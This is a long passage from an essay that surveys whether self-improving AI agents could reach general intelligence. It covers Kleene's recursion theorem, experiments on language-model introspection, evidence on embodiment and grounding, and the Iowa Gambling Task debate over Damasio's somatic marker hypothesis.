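where $\varphi_e$ is what program $e$ does and $\simeq$ means that the two programs behave identically. To construct $e$, let $d(u)$ be the program that runs $u$ on $u$'s own text and then runs whatever program comes out. Let $v$ be a program that computes $f(d(x))$ from any text $x$. Now set $e=d(v)$. Running $e$ means running $v$ on its own text, which produces $f(d(v))$, and then running that. Since $d(v)$ is $e$, the program $e$ does exactly what $f(e)$ does.

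If $f$ turns any text into a program that prints it, $e$ is a program that prints itself. Zhang and colleagues choose an $f$ that turns a program into one that simulates the original for a limited number of steps, scores the result, and writes an improved version. By Kleene's theorem, some program does all this to its own code. The limit is necessary because a simulation might otherwise never finish.

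### What the introspection threshold leaves out

Kleene's theorem shows that such a program exists, but not that a self-improving system has to be one. Zhang and colleagues address this with a further proof about a finite system that receives no copy of its own code from outside and can make any chosen change to any part of itself while leaving the rest alone. One permitted change is to change nothing. They argue that to do this, the system must write out its whole code correctly, so it must contain a complete description of itself. Because a finite text can't contain a full copy of itself plus anything else, the description has to work like the template in the self-printing program. They conjecture that this ability is a threshold for AI, as self-reproduction was for von Neumann's machines.

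The argument depends on two assumptions, that a system can modify every part of itself and that it does so by writing out a whole successor. An editor can correct a word on page 40 of a book without being able to recite the other pages. Similarly, when the ticket agent adds a line to its file, it leaves its other notes, its weights and its update rule unchanged. It can't rewrite every part of itself, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

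The theorem also doesn't cover a system that something else improves. In ordinary training, a separate program reads the weights, computes the gradient and changes the weights, so the model needs no description of them. Zhang and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't apply to a system that receives its own code from its environment, but they don't consider such a system autonomous. By that standard, a coding agent that opens its own source file isn't autonomous either, because the operating system supplies the file. The threshold therefore marks a kind of independence, but the claims about generality and acceleration don't require a system to be independent of its operating system.

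Crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee improvement either. Zhang and colleagues prove that a system with the right structure can eventually turn itself into any program, but in the proof the system goes through possible texts in order and accepts every one, good or bad. Von Neumann's machines could also improve without simulating themselves, because random changes to the blueprint would pass to their offspring and the more successful variants would spread. Evolution produced human brains this way, without any organism reading its own genome.

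A weaker version of the argument is persuasive. A system with a poor model of its own workings can't predict what a change to itself will do, so it has to try the change and see. This makes self-improvement slower and more dependent on good tests.

### Can an agent certify its own generality?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no agent can certify that it is generally intelligent. The argument draws on Rice's theorem (1953). No program can correctly decide, from the text of every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a certain property, unless all programs have it or none do. General intelligence, defined by success on tasks, is a property of behaviour. So no computable test, including one that an agent runs on itself, can be right about every agent.

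This result is limited in scope. A test could still be right about many agents and return no verdict on the others. Sampling can also show that an agent is reliable. If it passes 3,000 randomly chosen tasks in a row, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on tasks of that kind is below 0.1%. Like people, an agent could also be generally intelligent without being able to certify it. Majumdar's result counts against plans for self-improvement that depend on a perfect self-certificate. The agents in the 2026 experiments used test scores and feedback instead, and even the Gödel machine requires only a proof about each particular change.

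Majumdar also argues that generality is always relative to a range of tasks and a budget, and that a tiny change in the tasks can stop a system from counting as general. Suppose the standard is 95% and the ticket agent scores exactly that. If one booking in a hundred is replaced by a kind it always fails, its score drops to about 94% and it no longer qualifies. This happens mostly because the standard is a sharp cutoff, since the agent's ability hasn't changed and its average score has barely moved.

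### Can language models observe their own workings?

Asking a model about its thoughts doesn't settle whether it can observe them, because it could repeat the many descriptions of thinking in its training text. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, therefore planted "thoughts" in Claude models and tested whether the models detected them. He asked a model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and recorded its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. He then subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represented dust. Finally, he added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

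With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own answer. None of the released Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials with no injection, though the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%.

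Lindsey tested whether the injected pattern just made the model more likely to answer yes. On unrelated questions whose usual answer was no, the model didn't answer yes more often. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought because that gave it an opening to mention dust. But the success rate was still 18% in a version that let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing.

However, the prompts help the model. In a follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the prompt states that the researcher will inject a thought on half of the trials. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. He thinks a fairly simple detector of unusual activity could explain the main result. Such a detector would give the model real but very narrow access to its own workings.

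Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to learning from failure. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation and asked whether the word was intentional. The model said it was an accident. When he had also injected the pattern for bread into the model's earlier activations, it said the word was intentional and gave a reason. Its answers depended on something like a record of its intentions, but the reason it gave was invented.

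In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model's activity that it can report. For each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary, they calculated the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to say it, then or later, on average over 1,000 texts. They use the term J-space for the set of activations that can be made by combining a few of these patterns. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and name it, and it named soccer. When the researchers replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern before the model answered, it named rugby.

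They then split the model's full representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The inside part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. The method explains some of this difference, because they had chosen the patterns for their effect on the model's output.

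*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Claude read a Spanish passage while researchers swapped its internal pattern for Spanish with the one for French. When asked which language it was reading, Claude said French, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the main contents of the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently but did much worse at flexible reasoning. This is evidence that general intelligence may need some information that the whole system can use and report. Claude's workspace emerged in training without anyone designing it, so the need for one may not be much of an obstacle.

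A system can report some of its thoughts without having better information about itself than an outsider could get. Binder and others found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict it. But when Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested 21 models' judgements about language, they found that a very similar model could predict a model's judgements about as well as the model itself could.

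Dehaene and colleagues mention that when Claude explains how it added two numbers, its explanation has little to do with how it got the answer. An agent that writes its own lessons can misdiagnose its failures for the same reason, and annotators found many agents doing so. A record of what the agent did, combined with an external check, is better evidence than the agent's own explanation.

### Learning without awareness

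People also learn without knowing how. In 1953, a brain operation for epilepsy left Henry Molaison, known to researchers as H.M., almost unable to form new memories of facts and events. The psychologist Brenda Milner later asked him to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. Most people find this hard at first because their hand seems to move the wrong way. Over three days, H.M. made fewer and fewer errors, although he didn't remember doing the task before.

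H.M. therefore learned from his errors without knowing that he had learned anything. But he was awake and could see each error as he made it, so his case doesn't show that people can learn such a skill without conscious experience. This sort of learning can also be limited. In the 1980s, Elizabeth Glisky, Daniel Schacter and Endel Tulving taught computer commands to people with severe memory loss. The patients could learn the commands with a lot of repetition, but had trouble using them when a question was worded differently.

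An agent with frozen weights and a file of notes has a record of what happened, but its underlying skill doesn't change. This is nearly the opposite of H.M., whose skill changed without such a record. Most people have both a record and a skill that changes, which may be part of why they can apply a lesson in a new setting.

Simple conditioning gives better evidence of learning without awareness. If a tone overlaps with a puff of air to the eye, a person can learn to blink at the tone without noticing the connection. But if there is a gap of a second or two between the tone and the puff, according to Dehaene and colleagues, the person has to be aware of the tone to keep it in mind until the puff arrives.

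Much of the feedback that an agent gets arrives late, like a client's complaint. Early signs suggest that the J-space helps a model connect events separated by a delay. Dehaene and colleagues report preliminary tests in which a model saw sequences whose first word determined the last, so that "violin" at the start always meant "river" at the end. Suppressing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words came in between, but not when the two words were adjacent. These results don't mean that only a conscious system can learn from delayed feedback, since the ticket agent can save the booking in a file and look it up when the complaint arrives a month later.

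### Does understanding need consciousness?

John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is still the best-known argument that such an agent wouldn't understand what it was doing. Searle imagined a man in a room who matches Chinese symbols by their shape, and argued that the man can't learn what the symbols mean from their shapes alone. A computer also works only with the form of its symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

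Many critics replied that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and still not understand a word. The critics can say that he would be running a second mind whose thoughts he didn't share, much as a computer runs a program. Neither side can use the answers to settle the dispute, because both accept that the answers would be the same either way.

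Searle later tied understanding to consciousness more directly. He argued that a mental state can be about something only if it could in principle become conscious. On this view, a machine that could never be conscious could never understand anything, however well it performed.

The room can also learn if some of its rules tell the man how to change the others. Suppose a slip of paper arrives with a complaint in Chinese. Following the rules, he crosses out one line of the rulebook and writes another, without knowing what either line means. The room never makes that mistake again, so Searle would have to accept that it had corrected the error, even if he denied that it had understood the complaint.

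Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, such as making information available for speech, planning and memory. Dehaene and Naccache take this view of consciousness. They hold that being conscious of something means that it has entered a global workspace, which a machine could also have. They require two functions for consciousness, and they think Claude already has one, making selected information available throughout the system, but they see only preliminary signs of the other, self-monitoring. In the same commentary, researchers at Eleos AI Research, which studies possible consciousness in AI, call the J-space results the most significant evidence so far from inside language models, but remain very uncertain whether the models experience anything.

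Neither functionalism nor Searle's view gives a good reason to think that a self-updating agent must fall short of human ability. If functionalists are right, consciousness may be necessary for general intelligence, but a machine could become conscious by acquiring the right functions. If Searle is right, a machine could perform every function just as well without understanding.

Dehaene and Naccache list important differences between Claude and a person. One is that Claude has no enduring memory of its own past and probably no sense of continuing from one day to the next. A self-updating agent's file of past bookings would supply some of that memory, though the agent would have to read about its past each time instead of remembering it.

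## Does general intelligence require a body?

The ticket agent has never boarded a train. It books a client with two suitcases and a toddler onto a journey with a four-minute change, because the timetable allows it. Anyone who had carried a suitcase up station stairs would have known the client needed more time. After the client misses the connection and complains, the agent adds a line to its file saying that people with luggage and small children need at least 15 minutes.

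Some philosophers and scientists think that a system without a body will always lack something important, though their reasons differ. A body might be part of what thinking is. It might be necessary for becoming intelligent, even if a mind could later do without it. Or it might give words their meaning.

### Thinking with the body

In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued that a living thing and its world take shape together, through the creature's history of acting and perceiving. They rejected the idea that a mind builds an inner picture of a world that is already there. One of their main examples is colour. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor where most people have three, so the colours an animal sees depend on its body as well as on the light.

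If thinking is by nature something that a living body does, a program on a server can't think. But like Searle's argument about understanding, this could be true even of a machine that outperformed people at everything. To count against the claim that such a program could approach general intelligence, the argument has to predict a task the program would fail at.

In 1999, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed a theory that does make predictions, at least about people. He argued that concepts are partial replays of experience rather than abstract symbols in the brain, so thinking about a hammer reactivates some of the experience of seeing one, feeling its weight and swinging it. Psychologists call this approach grounded cognition. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* explains that, under this approach, concepts can be grounded in the surroundings as well as in the body.

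If people understand language in this way, a sentence about a movement should prepare them to make that movement. In 2002, Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak seemed to have found this effect. Volunteers judged whether sentences made sense, and answered yes by moving a hand either towards or away from their body. They responded about 9% faster when the movement matched the sentence, such as when they moved their hand towards their body for "Art handed you the pen".

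Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, including Glenberg, repeated a version of the experiment in 18 laboratories for *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (2021). They fixed the methods in advance and analysed results from 1,278 people. No laboratory found a reliable effect. Among native English speakers, the average effect was within about 10 milliseconds of zero, and the researchers had decided beforehand to treat anything below 50 milliseconds as negligible.

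Morey and colleagues point out that other evidence for grounded cognition remains, including brain scans that show activity in movement areas when people process language. But that activity could be a by-product of understanding, and even a successful replication would not have ruled this out.

People who have never been able to make a movement provide a better test of whether understanding it depends on the body. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* summarises earlier studies in which people born unable to make hand movements recognised hand actions as quickly and accurately as anyone else. It also reports that people whose faces had been paralysed from birth recognised facial expressions efficiently, though they may have compensated with unusually good visual skills. In *Embodying functionally relevant action sounds in patients with spinal cord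 injury*, people with paralysed legs recognised the sounds of leg actions as well as able-bodied people did.

The body does seem to help with harder cases. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, people born without arms recognised mimed hand actions normally, but had more trouble with hand actions than leg actions when they saw only a few moving points of light. Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) found in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements* that people born with one hand made more errors than amputees or two-handed people when judging whether a hand was left or right. The amputees had once had both hands, so past experience may explain the difference.

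### Learning through a body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people's bodies and needs make what matters in a situation stand out, without their using rules to work it out. A tired person, for example, sees a chair as somewhere to sit. Dreyfus later applied the argument to neural networks, which can generalise from their examples in endless ways. He thought a network would need something like a human body and human needs to generalise as people do.

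This point matters for learning from failure because Chollet's table of stored situations could generalise only as far as its rule for measuring similarity allowed. Dreyfus in effect says that people get their rule from having bodies, but a machine might learn much of that rule from human writing. The ticket agent's language model can group toddlers, suitcases and wheelchairs as reasons to allow more time, because people have often written about all three that way.

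In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued from evolution that reasoning and language must be fairly simple once a creature can cope with the physical world. Life took billions of years to produce animals that could move around and sense their surroundings well, whereas writing is only about 5,000 years old. He therefore built robots in layers, starting with one that avoided obstacles, then adding one that made the robot wander and another that made it explore. Each layer connected sensing to action without a detailed central model, since the robot could always sense the world directly.

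AI has since developed in nearly the opposite order. Language models now produce proofs of open mathematical problems, while folding laundry is still hard for robots. A machine can therefore learn mathematics before it learns to move around, at least if it can learn from text. But people with bodies wrote that text, so the success of language models shows that a learner doesn't need its own body without showing that intelligence could have arisen in a world where nothing had a body.

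The best-known experiment on whether learning requires action used kittens. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein described raising ten pairs of kittens with very little normal visual experience, most of them in darkness. For three hours a day, each pair went into a lit drum with striped walls. One kitten could walk around, and bars and pulleys transferred its movements to a small basket that carried the other. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

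The kittens that had walked learned to stretch out their paws when lowered towards a surface, and to avoid an apparent drop. The passive kittens did neither. They could move their heads and legs in the basket, but walking movements didn't change what they saw, so they lacked the connection between action and result.

After two days of moving freely in a lit room, however, the passive kittens behaved normally on these tests. The experiment also tested only whether they could use vision to guide movement, an ability one would expect to depend heavily on action. Children with spinal muscular atrophy are better evidence about general intelligence. The disease makes their muscles very weak, and some never walk. A 2002 study led by Alexander von Gontard found that their intelligence was in the normal range. These children still act on the world by looking, speaking and getting other people to do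 things, so a learner may still need to act, though not necessarily in the usual ways.

### What words mean to a system without a body

In 1990, Stevan Harnad illustrated what he called the symbol grounding problem with the example of someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more symbols, never to the things they refer to. He suggested that a system has to connect some words directly with things by learning to recognise those things through its senses. It can then build other meanings from those words. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes".

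A system might not need many grounded words. Harnad and others calculated in 2016 that about 1% of the words in a dictionary are enough to define all the rest. But by Harnad's standard, a language model trained only on text has no grounded words. In *Language writ large*, Harnad suggests that such models may perform as well as they do partly because language at a very large scale has constraints that make up for some of what they lack.

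Whether that is enough is partly an empirical question. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if grounded and ungrounded systems represent concepts in measurably the same way, there is little reason to think grounding matters for the purpose at hand. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for about 4,400 English words. Thousands of people had already rated the words on scales such as how pleasant a flower is and how much one experiences it by smell or by moving the torso. The researchers asked four language models for the same ratings.

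At first the models replied that they had no bodies and couldn't answer questions about sensing and moving, so the researchers asked how much humans experience each thing. They therefore tested what the models know about human experience, not whether they have any themselves.

They then checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no clear evidence that the model agreed less.

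| Model | Trained on | General scales, such as pleasantness (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between general and bodily scales is probably real, because the researchers had far fewer pairs of people to compare on the sensory scales (105, against 22,730 on the general ones), which would have made a difference harder to detect there. They suggest that movement may have been hardest because people rarely write about which parts of their bodies they use, or because this knowledge depends more on having a body, but the ratings aren't enough to determine which.

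Training on images seems to have helped. The more closely people rated a scale as related to vision, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5, and this relationship accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between scales. For Gemini and its text-only predecessor PaLM, the figure was 26%. GPT-4 also did better on touch, even though it had no touch data, presumably because things that look soft often feel soft. The newer models differed from the older ones in other ways too, but a general increase in ability wouldn't obviously favour scales related to vision.

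Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, ask how much sensory information language already contains. A model could have learned such information but use it poorly when asked to rate words. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, found some evidence of this. They trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings, without giving it a body, and measured how closely its pattern of similarities between words matched the human pattern. On 1,572 English words, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match.

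Training on Dutch ratings also raised the match on English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model got better at rating movement too. Its ratings improved much less when Wu and colleagues presented the information as questions and answers, so some of what it learned may have been specific to one task. The ratings it learned from also came from people with bodies.

The gap persists in newer models when the test is less direct. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 models on an exercise in which people list whatever properties come to mind for abstract concepts, and found a large and consistent gap between the models' answers and people's. It also cites studies in which models came close to people's ratings of emotional and sensory qualities. Models may therefore have learned more about human experience than their answers reflect when the question doesn't ask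 about it.

### What blind people know about colour

A person blind from birth has to learn about colour from other people. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and can reason about the causes and effects of colour. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that blind and sighted people agree most about natural things, such as bananas, and objects whose colour has a purpose, such as stop signs. We would expect this if blind people learned general explanations as well as individual facts.

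Learning without sight does leave some gaps, though. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. This resembles the language models that seemed to have learned more about human experience than they spontaneously used. However, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that even people who had been blind from an early age thought of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people did.

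Blind people might use their other senses to make sense of colour. John Locke wrote in 1690 of a blind man who thought that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* cites brain scans that make it less likely that blind people generally understand colour this way. When people compared colour words, the similarities between colours showed up in a visual area in sighted people but in language-related areas in blind people. So people can learn a great deal about one sense through language. Testing whether all the senses could be learned about through language alone would require a machine, since no person grows up without any senses.

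### Joining observation with action

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, take a middle position. They think people and animals learn so well because they combine learning by observation (System A) with learning by action (System B), and switch between them as needed. A baby gets better at telling human faces apart just by seeing them, but learns to walk mostly by trying. A third part, System M, selects which kind of learning to use and what to learn from.

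A learner that only observes can use enormous amounts of data, but it can't choose what happens next and has trouble distinguishing causes from correlations. Acting lets it do both, but is slow. A body has roughly 200 to 300 ways to move. If each of 200 joints had only two positions, there would be about $10^{60}$ possible postures, far too many to try. By watching first, a learner can find out which movements go together and what they usually lead to, which leaves much less to try. It can then act to get better observations, as a child does when turning a toy over to see the other side.

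System M would monitor simple signals, such as how often the system's predictions are wrong, and direct information accordingly. If the ticket agent had a System M, a run of wrong predictions on a new booking site might cause it to stop making real bookings and practise on a test page. Later it might replay the session and learn from it. At present people make most of these decisions. For example, developers arrange for a language model to learn from text first and from rewards afterwards.

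Dupoux and colleagues propose to design all three parts by simulated evolution. Let $\phi$ be the system's "genes", which determine its starting abilities $A_0$ and $B_0$ and its controller $M$. During each simulated life, the system learns in an environment, $E$:

$$(A_{i+1},B_{i+1})=\text{Update}(M,A_i,B_i,E)$$

An outer process then adjusts $\phi$ so that later systems do better over their whole lives. The controller doesn't change during a life, and people still choose the environments and the standard of success.

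The outer process may need millions of results, and each one takes an entire life. If a computer could simulate a five-year childhood in an hour, nearly 44,000 times faster than real time, a million childhoods would still take one computer 114 years, or a thousand computers about six weeks. The simulated world would also have to be rich enough for the system to learn something useful from it. Dupoux and colleagues call their design a tentative blueprint and think that fully autonomous learning of this kind is probably decades away.

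They offer no experiment showing that the combination works, and their claim that released AI models learn "essentially *nothing*" is too strong for agents that keep notes. But under their proposal, a learner may need to act and see what happens without needing arms and legs, two requirements that are often combined in arguments about embodiment. The controller's possible inputs include bodily signals such as pain and low energy, but only for systems that have bodies.

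### Is acting in software enough?

Unlike the kitten in the basket, a software agent affects what it sees next, as the ticket agent does when it submits a form. It can also run controlled tests to separate causes from correlations, and models can learn unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 through their own moves. Programming takes place in software, so an agent that learns to fix code by running it is already learning in the real environment and wouldn't gain anything from a body.

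Software is a much poorer substitute for a body when the task is physical. An agent can learn from a booking site that a connection exists, but not that the lift at the station is usually broken. Simulators can supply some of this experience. Dupoux and colleagues cite work in which simulated practice helped a humanoid robot walk over difficult real ground. But they say a training environment for their design would have to provide input for several senses, objects to handle, changing conditions and other agents to learn from, and run faster than real time. These requirements are hard to meet together because more realistic simulations usually run more slowly.

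A robot can avoid the problem of realism by learning from its actual work. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence described π\*0.6, a neural network that controls robots using camera images and written instructions. The robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes. They learned from demonstrations, from their own attempts, and from corrections by people who took over remotely when something was going wrong.

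The method deals with credit assignment by having the system estimate how much longer a job will take. If the estimate is 40 seconds, then five seconds later it should be 35. If it is 25 instead, the last action went better than predicted, and if it is 50, something went wrong. Training labels each action as better or worse than expected, and the robot then tries to take the better ones. The company reported that on some of the hardest tasks this more than doubled the number of jobs the robots completed in a given time and roughly halved their failures.

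Unlike most of the agents in the 2026 memory experiments, this system updated its weights from the results of its own actions. That makes it good evidence for the improvement claim, though the figures are the company's own. It is weak evidence for generality because people chose the jobs and judged the results, and practice at making espresso improved the robots' performance on that same task.

Physical experience is also slow to collect. At one attempt a minute, day and night, a single robot would need about 84 years to make as many attempts as AlphaZero played training games. A thousand robots that shared what they learned would need about a month, but someone would have to buy them, maintain them and clean up after failed attempts. Dupoux and colleagues note that much robot learning depends on people operating the machines remotely, which limits how many skills developers can add. They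 mention several methods from 2026 that let robots adapt while they work, but regard them as minor changes to an otherwise rigid system.

### Which abilities depend on a body?

The evidence that an ability depends on having a body is strongest for movement and for using the senses to guide movement. A paralysed plumber can diagnose a leak and explain how to repair it, but can't tighten the joint. An apprentice who had only read about plumbing might explain the repair nearly as well, but strip the thread on the first attempt, because the right amount of force is hard to put into words. Bodily experience also seems to help with some finer judgements, such as telling a left hand from a right one or recognising an action from very little information.

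The evidence doesn't show that mathematics, programming or language depends on a body in the same way, or that a system needs one to know about colour or recognise ordinary actions. Text can supply a surprising amount of that knowledge, and images can supply more, though models still describe human experience less well than people do.

How much this matters for the generality claim depends on what "across the board" includes. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out of their definition of AGI, so a system could meet it without having any. If the claim covers nursing, plumbing and cooking, the system will need some kind of body and probably a good deal of physical practice. But it wouldn't have to learn everything through that body. Developers could connect a robot to a model that had already learned most of what it knew from text and software, then use physical practice mainly to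 teach it what it couldn't learn from those sources.

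## Does general intelligence require emotion?

The manager of the ticket agent's office winces at a four-minute connection before she has worked out what is wrong with it. She has missed connections that short, and the memory brings back an unpleasant feeling. The ticket agent may have the same facts in its file, but it has no body to produce that feeling. If people need such feelings to learn from their mistakes, a system without them might know what went wrong last time and still choose badly.

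The neurologist Antonio Damasio gave the best-known version of this argument in *Descartes' Error* (1994). He proposed that when a choice turns out badly, the brain links that kind of choice with the body's reaction to the result, such as a racing heart or a tight stomach. Part of the reaction returns when the person considers a similar choice. Damasio called these signals somatic (bodily) markers. In his account, people quickly drop options with bad markers and reason carefully only about the rest.

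Using quick feelings to rule out options could save a lot of time. Suppose a trip has 400 possible combinations of trains and hotels, and thinking through each one takes half a minute. Considering them all would take over three hours. If a quick feeling ruled out 95% of them, considering the other 20 would take ten minutes, though the best combination might be among those ruled out.

Damasio also described an "as-if" loop, in which the brain represents the body's expected reaction, so the body doesn't have to react every time.

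### People who reasoned well and chose badly

Damasio developed the hypothesis to explain what happens to people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain above the eye sockets. The most famous is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an explosion in 1848 that drove an iron rod through his skull. He had no obvious loss of intellect, but he could no longer hold down a job and made risky financial decisions. Historians dispute parts of Damasio's account of Gage.

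A modern patient known as EVR provides better evidence because doctors could test him. He lost this part of his brain on both sides after a tumour. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) reports that his working memory, attention and knowledge of social rules were normal, and that he did better than most people on many reasoning tests. Yet he couldn't plan ahead, and he chose unsuitable friends and business partners. Later tests showed that he and similar patients had trouble expressing and feeling emotion, and Damasio thought this caused their bad decisions.

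### The Iowa Gambling Task

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa devised a card game to measure this problem. The player gets $2,000 in play money and can take cards from any of four decks. Every card wins the player money, but some cards also carry a loss. The experimenter says that some decks are worse than others, without saying which, and stops the game after 100 cards.

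| Deck | Win on each card | Cards with a loss, out of ten | Total loss over ten cards | Net result over ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 5 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | 1 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | 5 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | 1 | $250 | +$250 |

At these rates, a player who took all 100 cards from A and B would lose $2,500, more than the original stake. But the bad decks look better at first. One of them pays $100 nine times in a row before the first loss, of $1,250.

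In the first study, from 1994, 44 healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while six patients with frontal damage kept preferring A and B. EVR played several times and never learned. The patients also did badly in a version where the good decks had large losses and even larger wins, so they weren't simply chasing big wins.

In 1996 the researchers also measured the electrical conductivity of the players' skin, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Patients and healthy players both reacted after wins and losses. But only the healthy players also began to react in the few seconds before they took a card, and they reacted more strongly before taking one from a bad deck.

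A year later, Bechara and his colleagues interrupted the game at intervals to ask players what they knew. On average, healthy players had a hunch about the decks by about the 50th card and a clear understanding by about the 80th. The researchers reported that these players began to sweat before bad choices, and to prefer the good decks, before they had a hunch. About 30% of the healthy players played normally without ever reaching a clear understanding, while half of the patients reached one and still played badly.

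Those patients had knowledge but didn't act on it, like the language-model agents that stored sound lessons and then ignored them. Damasio's explanation is that the patients lacked the emotional signal that would have led them to act on what they knew.

### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the Iowa researchers had underestimated how much players knew because they asked only broad questions, such as what was going on in the game. Maia and McClelland had 20 students rate each deck and estimate its wins and losses. At every check from the 20th card onwards, most of the students identified one of the two decks that had paid best so far, and they identified these decks more reliably than they chose them. Another 20 students, who answered the original questions, played about equally well, so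 the detailed questions probably hadn't taught the first group how to play.

If players already know that a deck is dangerous, that knowledge may make them sweat, and the sweating needn't guide their choice. The sweating may also reflect risk more than bad outcomes. In the original game, the bad decks had the bigger swings between winning and losing. In 2002, Tomb and others gave the good decks the bigger swings instead. Players still preferred the good decks, but they sweated more before choosing them. Damasio's group replied that the sweating could reflect a positive marker in the new game and a negative one in the old. Maia and McClelland point out that players would then need something other than the sweating to distinguish the two markers.

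Dunn and colleagues add that people can learn the game without these reactions. They describe an experiment in which 96 students played a similar game. Only the best third sweated more before bad choices than before good ones, though the middle third also learned to play well.

Another possible explanation for the patients' difficulty is that they are slow to change a habit after the rewards change, which psychologists call a deficit in reversal learning. Players first learn that decks A and B pay well, then have to unlearn it. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this by reordering the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. Patients with the same kind of brain damage then did about as well as healthy players.

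Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that the hypothesis is about emotion and doesn't depend on whether players know what they are doing. Their main evidence had always come from patients like EVR, not from the card game. They also argue that abandoning a habit requires an emotional signal to stop. They question whether knowledge makes people sweat, because the patients who knew which decks were bad didn't sweat before choosing them.

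Maia and McClelland had suggested one answer, which is that the damage might cut the connections from knowledge to both sweating and choice. In their response, Maia and McClelland (2005) add that the damaged region connects directly to the striatum, a deeper part of the brain that helps select actions. Damage to the striatum also impairs reversal learning, so the stop signal may not need to go through the body. They claim only that the evidence can be explained without the hypothesis, not that they have disproved it.

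Later research found a weak relationship between skin responses and success in the game. In *Sweating the small stuff*, Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019) combined 15 studies of healthy players and found a correlation of 0.22 between anticipatory sweating and performance, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The difference in sweating between good and bad decks was even smaller, and they suspect that studies with negative results were less likely to be published. In 2023, *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reported stronger skin responses to losses in one experiment and to gains in another.

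There is reasonable evidence that emotional reactions accompany good choices, and perhaps that they help. The evidence that people need a signal from the body is much weaker. The as-if loop makes the body even less important, because if the brain can use a predicted bodily reaction instead of a real one, a machine might be able to do so too.

### Emotion as a value function

Ilya Sutskever made a similar comparison when he spoke to Patel in November 2025. He described a patient who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that the closest thing to emotion in machine learning is "some kind of a value function thing".

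A value function estimates how well things will go from a given situation onwards. If $r_1, r_2, r_3$ and so on are the rewards still to come, the value of situation $s$ is

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots\big]$$

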